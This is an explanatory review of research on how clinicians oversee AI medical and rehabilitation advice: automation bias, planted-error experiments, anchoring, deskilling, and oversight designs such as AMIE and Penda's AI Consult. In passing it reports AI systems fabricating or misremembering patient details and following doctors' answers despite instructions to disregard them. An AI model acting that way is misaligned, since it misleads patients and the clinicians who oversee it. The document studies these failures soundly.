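| What the professional obtains | How it can change a plan | What AI systems are beginning to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | A hot, swollen knee may be a reason to delay heavier exercise. | Wearable devices can supply heart rate and step counts, and some models can interpret photographs. None of this replaces pressing on a joint or testing a muscle by hand. |
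| Observed movement | A patient may manage a squat only by shifting her weight to the other leg. | Exercise apps already analyse movement through a camera, and researchers have tested language models on photographs of posture. |
| A workplace visit | The only way to the "light duties" desk may be up a ladder. | A model can use photographs or a written job description, but someone has to know what to photograph. |
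| A negotiated goal | A patient may accept a slower return to football if he can walk his daughter to school this month. | A chatbot can ask about goals and revise a plan. It cannot agree to new duties on an employer's behalf. |
| Knowledge of local services | The nearest falls class may have a four-month waiting list. | Systems with web search can find services, although online listings may be out of date. |

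Cameras have probably made the most progress with exercises, because these are repetitive and easy to film. A workplace visit is harder to replace, since it is often valuable because the professional notices something nobody thought to mention. An AI system could ask the worker to film the whole route to the desk, but only if something in the conversation suggested the route might be a problem.

Setting a goal also involves finding out why a patient objects to part of the plan. A man who turns down an evening exercise class may dislike groups, in which case a home programme might suit him. Or he may have nobody to look after his wife in the evening, and might happily attend a morning class. In *On paper it was a surgical success*, an interview study of medical specialists, many participants struggled to make this kind of distinction between a patient's preferences and circumstances.

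These advantages exist only if the professional actually assesses the patient. According to *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information*, clinicians often do not assess how well a patient functions in daily life, or do not record it when they do. Studies with actor patients have also found that nearly a third of the physical examination steps in doctors' notes never took place. An AI system that used those notes would treat the examination as real, and so would a professional who reviewed the plan without seeing the patient. Weiner and Schwartz (2014), in *Directly Observed Care*, argue that medical records and patient surveys both miss such lapses, so a health service may not know how much its clinicians examine patients.

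### The case for statistical rules

The best evidence against relying on professional judgement comes from a long line of research on prediction, which the psychologist Paul Meehl made famous with his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared the clinical method, in which an expert thinks about the information on a person and reaches a conclusion, with the statistical method, in which a formula or table combines that information in the same way every time.

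Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison of professional judgement with formal prediction back to a 1928 study of 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were in each prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

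Extra information did not necessarily make experts more accurate than a simple formula. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' grades after reading their test scores, school records, personality results and an eight-page form, and interviewing each student. A formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

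A 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia is closer to clinical planning. It compared predictions of how patients would respond, made with a 30-item scale, against those of the psychiatric staff. The published hit rates imply that the scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the staff for about 45%. Yet many of the scale's items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient. The staff's observations were useful, but combining them with the scale gave much more accurate predictions than the staff's own judgement did.

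By 1954, Meehl had about 20 such comparisons, and in nearly all of them the formula matched or beat the experts. Grove and four colleagues published a far larger meta-analysis in 2000, which the 1996 article summarises. It covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour, including diagnosis, treatment recommendations and treatment outcomes. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 8. A clear difference meant roughly 60% correct against 50%. In most studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. Their training and experience made little difference to how they compared with the formula.

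Grove and Meehl also answer clinicians' usual objections. Some clinicians say they use both methods, but Grove and Meehl reply that the two often disagree about the same person, and someone must then choose between them. Some say their job is to change what happens to patients, not to predict it, but choosing a treatment depends on predicting that it will work better than the alternatives.

Another common objection is that every patient is unique. Grove and Meehl give the example of a doctor who recommends an operation but refuses, for that reason, to say how often it succeeds, which few patients would find reassuring. Grove and Meehl do accept that it is difficult to choose which group of past patients to use. The hospital cleaner with the new knee can be grouped with people who have had knee replacements, people with numb feet or people who care for a disabled relative, and his chances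 may differ in each group. In a complex case, there may be almost no past patients with the same combination.

### How far this applies to a language model

Some medical research favours formulas less strongly. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosis were rarely better than clinicians' judgement. Rules that missed fewer cases of disease generally gave more false alarms. The review covered a limited number of studies, but it concerns decisions that clinicians make every day.

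The formulas in Grove's meta-analysis always gave the same answer for the same facts, and researchers had checked those answers against people's actual outcomes. An LLM's answers can vary from run to run, and researchers have rarely checked its rehabilitation plans against patients' outcomes. The formulas' record is therefore a reason to trust a validated prediction of recovery, but it gives little direct support to an LLM's exercise programme.

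The research findings about people apply whatever software they use. Experts weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, and having more facts can make them more confident without making them more accurate. Published expert plans scored below those of the leading models in Cao and colleagues' comparison, so professionals cannot assume that their own plan is better than the AI's.

### The professor with the broken leg

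Meehl thought that people should sometimes override a formula. In his 1954 book, he imagined one that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a particular night. A sensible person who then learned that the professor had just broken his leg would abandon that estimate.

The broken leg justifies an exception because anyone can confirm it, its effect is nearly certain, and it is too rare for the formula to have included it. A feeling that the professor has seemed tired lately meets none of these conditions, although it might be just as persuasive to the person who has it.

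People see too many exceptions to a formula. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded in 1989 that when clinicians were free to depart from a formula, they made more wrong changes than right ones. This can happen even to a careful clinician who catches every real exception. Suppose a formula makes correct yes-or-no predictions for 80 of 100 patients. The clinician spots two real exceptions, for whom the formula is wrong, and corrects both predictions. She also changes the predictions for ten other patients who seem unusual, but the formula was right about eight of them. She has corrected four predictions and spoiled eight, so accuracy falls from 80% to 76%.

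Overriding a yes-or-no prediction improves accuracy only if the formula would have been wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician changes. If a formula is right 80% of the time overall, the clinician needs strong enough evidence to expect it to be right less than 50% of the time in similar cases. Unusual details about a patient usually don't provide evidence that strong.

People see exceptions anyway, probably in part because almost every patient has something unusual about them and it is easy to invent a story in which that detail matters. Poor feedback probably contributes too. If a physiotherapist delays a patient's return to work and the patient recovers, the delay looks wise, but nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered as well without it.

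### A test for overriding AI advice

Meehl's example suggests a test for professionals to apply before replacing AI advice with their own. They should be able to name a specific fact that was missing from the AI's input or that the AI gave too little weight, and that fact should have a known effect on the decision. They should also record the fact and the change so that someone can check them later.

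The fact must be specific enough for another person to confirm, such as "he cannot feel a light touch on the soles of his feet" rather than "he doesn't seem ready." Checking the AI's input prevents the professional from counting the same fact twice. If the AI has already shortened a worker's hours because of her fatigue, cutting them again for the same reason may make the plan too cautious.

If the fact was missing from the request, the simplest response may be to add it and see whether the new plan is better. If it was included, the professional can run the request several times with and without it. If the plan stays the same, the fact probably has little effect on it. Asking the model whether it considered the fact is less reliable, because the model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it produced the plan.

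An effect is known when a guideline, a study or well-understood physiology connects the fact to the decision. In rehabilitation, the evidence will often be weaker than it was for the broken leg, and the professional may have to rely on a probable effect. The professional should then record the effect as probable, along with a date for reviewing the change.

A professional should have to pass this test before replacing AI advice, but not before pausing a plan to investigate. A physiotherapist who suspects a blood clot should stop the exercises and arrange an urgent assessment, even though the suspicion may be wrong. Plain errors do not need the test either. If a plan recommends a tablet that does not exist, checking a drug database is enough to confirm the error.

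If a physiotherapist dislikes an AI's plan but cannot point to a fact that supports the objection, that does not prove the plan is right. Meehl's argument for leaving a formula alone depends on the formula having a good record, and an LLM's plan often has none. The plan may therefore be as untested as the physiotherapist's judgement. The sensible next step is to examine the patient again, check a guideline or ask a colleague.

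#### A justified override

Suppose an AI plan for the hospital cleaner includes standing barefoot on one leg. The request to the AI mentioned his diabetes, but nobody had recorded that his feet were numb. The physiotherapist presses a thin nylon thread against his soles, a standard test of sensation, and he can't feel it at several points.

The AI did not know that the patient's feet were numb, which another clinician could confirm in a few minutes. It is well known that numbness makes a fall more likely and that a patient with numb feet can cut or blister a bare foot without noticing. The physiotherapist therefore changes the exercise to balance practice in shoes beside a rail. She records the test result and the reason for the change, and arranges to check his feet and balance in four weeks. She leaves the rest of the plan unchanged unless the numbness affects that too.

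#### An unjustified override

In a second invented case, an office manager has had ordinary low back pain for three weeks, with no sign of a serious cause. The request to the AI includes her worry about making it worse. Under the AI plan, she returns to work for half days, with breaks to move around, and the physiotherapist calls her after the second shift. The physiotherapist replaces this with three weeks at home because, in his experience, anxious patients do badly when pushed.

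Her anxiety is real, but the request mentioned it, and the plan allows for it with short shifts and an early call. The physiotherapist has no new information about her. Guidelines generally advise people with this kind of pain to stay active, so a longer rest could reinforce her fear. He also hasn't written down what he expects the rest to achieve, so there will be nothing to check when she comes back.

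A different finding could justify changing the same plan. If he examined her and found new weakness in one foot, he would have a specific sign of possible nerve damage that was missing from the AI's input. He should then stop the planned return and arrange a prompt medical assessment.

She might still recover well after three weeks at home, just as the cleaner might fall despite the rail. One outcome is little evidence of whether an override was wise. Grove and Meehl recommend that clinics tally correct and incorrect predictions, a task they say a trainee or clerk could do, and judge the results after a few hundred cases. Overrides are harder to score than predictions because nobody sees what would have happened under the original plan, and a reviewer's changes do not always improve a draft. But if a service records the reason for each override, it can at least compare patients whose plans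 changed because of an examination finding with those whose plans changed because of a general impression.

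## Do professionals catch the mistakes in AI advice?

Professionals catch some mistakes in AI advice, but experiments suggest that they miss many. In a 2025 simulation, primary care doctors missed the mistakes in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts they checked. Doctors also reject some correct advice. Most of these experiments tested doctors on diagnoses or messages to patients, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a therapist would check a rehabilitation plan.

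### Why checking a draft differs from making a plan

A physiotherapist who writes a plan lists the patient's problems, decides which matters most and then chooses exercises. If she reviews a draft instead, she starts with the exercises and looks for any that seem wrong. The draft already reflects choices about which problems to treat and in what order.

People who see someone else's answer first tend to shift their own towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this in pathology by asking participants to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without an AI estimate. When participants could see the AI's estimate, they gave it nearly as much weight as their own independent one. This is reasonable if the two estimates are about equally accurate, but it makes participants' answers worse when the AI's estimate is much less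 accurate.

Omissions are harder to notice than wrong statements because there is no text to check. GPT-4.1's knee programme did not mention protecting the graft, so a reviewer would have had to remember that precaution unprompted. Older automation caused the same difficulty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and monitoring tasks acted on incorrect advice from automated systems and also overlooked problems that the systems failed to flag.

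Time pressure makes both kinds of error easier to miss. If checking a single line means opening a hospital record or ringing an employer, it can take longer than the three minutes ChatGPT-4 saved on each letter in Al Ghouch's study. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more often when its output is harder to verify. This is worrying for complex cases, where the relevant facts may be spread across several records and people.

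Finally, serious errors may be rare. If one plan in 50 contains a serious error, a physiotherapist who reviews ten plans a day will see about one a week. After many good drafts, careful reading can start to feel pointless. In the experiments below, 22% to 50% of cases contained planted errors, so reviewers in ordinary practice may be less alert than the participants were. But the participants may have tried less hard, because they knew that no real patient would suffer if they missed something.

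Fluent writing could make mistakes harder to catch, because a confidently worded, well-organised plan may seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but notes that the studies it identified did not test the idea directly.

### Experiments with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area to reply to 18 patient messages, starting from AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed them before "sending" the replies.

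Each of the four faulty AI-generated drafts got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary by PcMED Project. On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one addressed the errors in all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the study cannot show how many errors they would have made writing the replies themselves.

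Clinicians may be more selective in daily work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing before sending. The editing suggests that clinicians read the drafts, but it doesn't show that they found the dangerous errors, since a doctor might shorten a long reply and leave a wrong dose in it.

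Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

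Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score covers all six cases, but the second group received flawed advice on only three. If those three account for the whole difference, that group scored about 28 points lower on them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

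The 14-point difference probably reflects both harm from incorrect advice and benefit from correct advice, since the comparison group had correct advice for every case. The two effects can't be separated because no group worked without ChatGPT. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in an earlier simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, incorrect AI recommendations did reduce diagnostic accuracy below its level without AI.

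The largest effects come from an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
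|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. But the researchers had made up the suggestions, and a real product might not make such frequent or convincing mistakes. The radiologists also had to choose one category for each image, whereas a therapist can change one line of a rehabilitation plan and keep the rest, so these percentages are weak evidence of how many errors a therapist would miss.

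### Rejecting correct advice

A reviewer who rejected every AI draft would score perfectly on a measure that counts only missed errors, but would also throw away advice that was better than their own.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both mistakes. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with its sources. The AI system used Llama 4 Scout, a model that anyone can download, and searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven of them improved and one got worse.

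For most answers, the doctor and the AI were both right or both wrong at first. Either mistake could appear only in the remaining answers, where one was right and the other was wrong.

| Who was right at first | Number of answers | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 171 | 110 doctors' answers changed to the AI's | 61 did not |
| Only the doctor | 48 | 31 doctors' answers stayed the same | 17 did not |

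Doctors made each mistake, rejecting correct advice or accepting wrong advice, about 35% of the time it was possible. Rejecting correct advice was still more than three times as common overall, because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with the doctor. A less accurate AI would have had more chances to mislead doctors. The counts also do not measure which mistake would do more harm. A doctor who ignores good advice is no worse off than before, but a patient may suffer if a doctor abandons a correct treatment.

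*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found the opposite balance with OpenAI's GPT-o3. Physicians trusted an incorrect answer in 49 cases (23.9%) and distrusted a correct one in 5 (4.6%). The two percentages have different denominators, about 205 and 109 cases, so their ratio can mislead. Physicians also reported how willing they were to rely on an answer, which may differ from what they would do with a patient.

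An earlier trial suggests that doctors can gain very little from a model that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use their usual resources with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. Some doctors may have rejected good answers, and others may have asked GPT-4 questions that did not produce them, but the scores do not show how often either happened.

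More experienced professionals seem to rely less on AI advice, whether the advice is good or bad. In the pathology experiment, participants who reported more professional experience moved less towards the AI's estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* points out that this protects them from bad suggestions but may make them underuse accurate ones. A service that gave all its reviews to senior staff might therefore catch more errors but lose more of the AI's benefit.

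### Whether relying on AI weakens skill

If regular use of AI makes professionals less skilled, their reviews could get worse over time. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen.

Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the doctors began using AI regularly. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist they had expected only a small effect.

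The study was retrospective and observational, and the researchers acknowledged the limits of that design, according to a press release on Scimex. Workloads or the mix of patients could have changed when the software arrived. The fall was also larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers, though unusually high rates often fall back by chance.

The detection rate may have been lower because the doctors had become used to waiting for the software to mark something and looked less carefully without it, rather than because they had lost a skill. If so, their performance might recover quickly once they stopped using AI, whereas a lost skill would probably take longer to rebuild.

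*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed the same 13 doctors before, during and after they used AI. The analysis covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025 and measured how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
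|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the doctors stopped using it, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final stage, so the results for that group are uncertain too. The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI.

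*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another observational colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring. Overall, the evidence for a loss of skill is mixed, and it concerns spotting growths on a video, which uses different abilities from planning treatment. A physiotherapist who mostly edits AI drafts might get less practice at deciding what to treat first, which was a weakness of Grok 4's plans in Cao and colleagues' comparison. The colonoscopy studies cannot show whether that happens.

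Even a temporary drop in effort would matter for oversight. In a comment on the Polish study collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert said that people often expect a human to oversee AI decisions, which is a problem if using AI leads that human to put less effort into their own decisions. But the expert also said that patients may not mind if AI finds more cancers overall.

### Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's

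An obvious remedy for anchoring is to have professionals decide before they see the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this order in experiments on diagnosing skin conditions. Both lay people and doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, and written explanations from an LLM had a particularly strong effect on doctors, as Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* explains. Experienced doctors still resisted incorrect advice better than lay people did, according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026).

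*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Some saw the AI's analysis first, while others gave their own answers first and could then revise them.

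Doctors who saw the AI's advice before answering averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75%, then 82% after seeing the advice and revising their answers. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant. On final diagnoses and next steps, however, doctors who saw the advice first scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a significant difference.

The two results are compatible. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so doctors who deferred to it would usually have improved their scores. The trial included no planted errors, so it provides little evidence about whether deciding first helps a reviewer catch them. If an AI system is usually better than its reviewers, making them decide first may protect against its worst mistakes but also lead them to reject some of its good advice.

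AI advice can still mislead doctors who make their own decision first. The dermatology doctors in Chanda's study all committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, but they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that it contradicted. In Everett's trial, scores on final diagnoses and next steps fell in 8% of cases after doctors consulted the AI as a second opinion.

The AI can also anchor on the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. When doctors had pasted in their own answers, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard those answers when making its own assessment. When the AI went first, the figure was 3%. A professional who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down their own judgement but keep it out of the request.

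Writing a full rehabilitation plan before opening the draft would use up the time that AI is supposed to save. A physiotherapist could instead note the patient's main problem, the most serious risk and anything the plan must avoid. For the hospital cleaner, "numb feet, blood thinner, lifts his wife" would take a few seconds to write and give the reviewer something to look for. This shorter version is a suggestion that the trials above did not test.

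### Showing uncertainty and evidence

Another approach is for the AI to withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but led clinicians to miss more diagnoses. They may have taken the missing answer as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. A similar misunderstanding could occur in rehabilitation if a plan omitted driving because the AI's advice was likely to be wrong, and the reviewer assumed that driving was safe.

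Withholding answers negatively affected clinicians who were new to AI, but not those who had used it before. The experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their familiarity with AI may not explain the difference. According to the paper, clinicians may have needed more training to understand what a withheld answer meant.

Showing the evidence behind an AI's answer can help doctors correct their own mistakes, but it can also lead them to accept the AI's mistakes. In Chanda's study, doctors who had been wrong adopted the AI's correct answer 76.9% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34% when they thought none did. When the AI was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they saw support for the AI's answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw none.

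These figures do not prove that the sources changed the doctors' minds. The doctors rated the sources after reading the AI's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge the sources separately, but people may not be able to do so completely. A randomised comparison of the same answers with and without sources would be stronger evidence.

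Other kinds of explanation have similar problems. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study by Umerenkov and colleagues, LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

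Highlighted evidence may work better when it lets a reviewer check a fact quickly. For example, a link from "no weight-bearing restrictions" to the surgeon's letter would let the reviewer see whether the surgeon wrote that, but it would not help them notice a restriction that the plan had left out.

### Checklists and a second AI

A checklist prompts reviewers to look for omissions. For knee surgery, the questions could be whether the plan protects the graft, uses tests to decide when to progress and gives a realistic date for returning to sport. GPT-4.1's programme would have failed all three. Reviewers could also answer the questions from the patient's record before reading the draft, which might reduce anchoring.

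None of the trials described here tested a checklist for reviewing AI advice, so its effect on missed errors is uncertain. A checklist covers only the omissions someone predicted, and complex cases produce unusual ones. Reviewers may also tick every box without checking the plan, especially if most plans pass.

There is some trial evidence for using a second AI to check the first. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each case. Each rating was the average of judgements by three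 LLMs from different model families.

The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain, although the interval includes very small effects. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show how much the second opinion contributed on its own.

The planted errors may also have been easier for other models to find than the errors ChatGPT makes on its own. If researchers insert a mistake that LLMs would rarely make, three other LLMs will probably notice it. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then make wrong advice look correct. All the models would also be missing any fact that nobody had recorded, such as the cleaner's numb feet.

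### Whether human review is only symbolic

These results support part of a broader criticism of human oversight. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint article published in *The Lancet* on 6 June 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that keeping a human in the loop works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as real protection. A brief search found no published reply.

The article gives three reasons. AI can spread existing inequities on a much larger scale than a single clinician could. A lone reviewer, whom oversight rules treat as neutral, may not notice harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once. And clinicians often work under conditions that prevent them from examining AI output properly. In many low- and middle-income countries, for example, they have so many patients that constant human review would be unrealistic and possibly riskier, according to the article.

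*Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), describes an AI tool that marks a thyroid cyst as highly suspicious when the specialist looking at the ultrasound scan sees that it is harmless. If the specialist accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking blame if the AI turns out to be right. A busy clinician could therefore have good reason to accept advice that is probably wrong, even without automation bias.

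The experiments support the claim that review often fails, but calling it "symbolic" in general overstates the problem. Doctors in Chanda's study resisted about two-thirds of the wrong advice that conflicted with their own correct answers, and the traffic-light trial suggests that better design can improve review. The Lancet article's point about inequity is harder to assess from these trials because they measured average accuracy, not whom the remaining errors harmed.

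Abulibdeh and colleagues propose giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that build and use AI. They also want "co-reasoning", in which the AI's output is one of several contributions to a clinical discussion. Everett's trial tested something close to this. Its software set out where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, and critiqued each diagnosis. The doctors' scores improved, but in 10% of the cases where the doctor answered first, the AI left out the comparison.

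## How do clinical and rehabilitation services organise the review of AI advice?

Services mainly organise review in three ways. A professional can approve each piece of AI advice before the patient receives it, AI can check a professional's plan, or software can treat patients and pass some of them to a professional. None of these is best for every patient. If a service can tell which cases are complex, fully assessing those cases can catch more of the serious errors than quickly approving every plan.

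### Approving every message before release

Google's AMIE system (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (July 2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested a "guardrailed" version, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, that could ask questions but had to leave every diagnosis and treatment recommendation to a doctor.

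The software first interviews the patient. A separate AI component checks each of the software's replies before it is sent and rewrites any that contain advice specific to the patient. The software then writes a clinical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later edits the note and the draft with the full transcript open beside them, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Because the doctor does not have to be present during the interview, one doctor can review several cases in a row.

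Actors played the patients in 60 invented scenarios, and 20 experienced primary care doctors served as reviewers. For comparison, less experienced doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. The reviewers did not know who or what had conducted each interview.

The reviewers sent AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 56 of 60 scenarios (93.3%). Other doctors then rated the quality of the diagnoses before and after the edits. The edits improved the diagnoses in 4 scenarios, worsened them in 13 (21.7%) and made no difference in 43.

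One reason may be that AMIE's diagnoses left little room for improvement. Its list included the correct condition in 91.7% of scenarios, so reviewers had far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. Their edits improved AMIE's follow-up recommendations but tended to make its choice of tests worse. Interviews with the reviewers and analysis of their edits suggested that they consistently corrected details AMIE had fabricated or recalled incorrectly.

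The raters thought the reviewers had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. It is hard to know who was right, since the reviewers had no special training for the task and may have had a different kind of clinic in mind. Still, a service that counted only approvals would have recorded a 93.3% success rate and missed this disagreement.

Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Doctors don't usually hold consultations by typing, so the time saved compared with an ordinary appointment is unknown. AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than those from human interviewers, probably because its notes were longer.

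The reviewers also wanted more ways to contact the patient. They could send the message or request a consultation, but they could not ask the patient a question before finishing the review. For the hospital cleaner with the knee replacement, a short call about what he lifts at home might be more useful than ten minutes of editing.

All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the scenarios had known answers. Vedadi and colleagues describe a more intensive arrangement at Alan, a telehealth platform, where a general practitioner must rate every reply from a chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit replies or take over the conversation, and reviews the whole transcript at the end. The doctor can therefore step in while the patient is still there, but a doctor has to be available whenever patients are chatting.

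### A later study with real patients

Google's researchers and a Boston hospital have since tried AMIE with real patients, under a different arrangement. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, recruited people who had booked urgent care appointments between April and November 2025. AMIE, now running on Gemini 2.5, interviewed each patient up to five days before the visit. It told them about possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, before their doctor had seen the conversation.

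A different doctor watched each chat live through screen sharing. This supervisor had to interrupt if a patient might harm themselves or someone else, became very distressed by the chat, asked to stop, or seemed at risk of clinical harm from what AMIE wrote. None of the 100 completed chats met these criteria, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Supervisors spoke to three patients to clarify or correct something, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

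The treating doctors were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the appointment. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to read either. If the service had relied on the doctors to catch AMIE's mistakes, more than a quarter of these patients would have had no check.

Raters who did not know the source of each plan found AMIE's treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. This may be because the doctors knew more about the patient and the clinic. Neither the patients nor the doctors saw AMIE's plans, so the study does not show whether a reviewer would have fixed them. Live supervision also occupied a doctor during every chat, which is a sensible precaution in a trial but would take up a lot of doctors' time in a routine service.

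### AI that checks the clinician's plan

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, reverses these roles. Its clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see patients on their own and make the decisions. A tool called AI Consult checks their work as they enter it in the patient's record.

When an officer moves on from a field, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the officer can choose to open, or red for a serious concern. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though she can keep her original decision.

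The timing of the check took several attempts to get right. In an early design, the software checked the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. A physiotherapy service would probably have the same problem if a warning arrived after the patient had practised the exercises.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound from a baby's heart, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credited AI Consult with helping her find a sign she would otherwise have missed. The software could not listen to the baby's chest, so its help depended on Njeri examining him.

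#### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers who had the AI decision support tool with officers who did not. Penda had assigned them at random within 15 clinics. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Independent doctors rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits.

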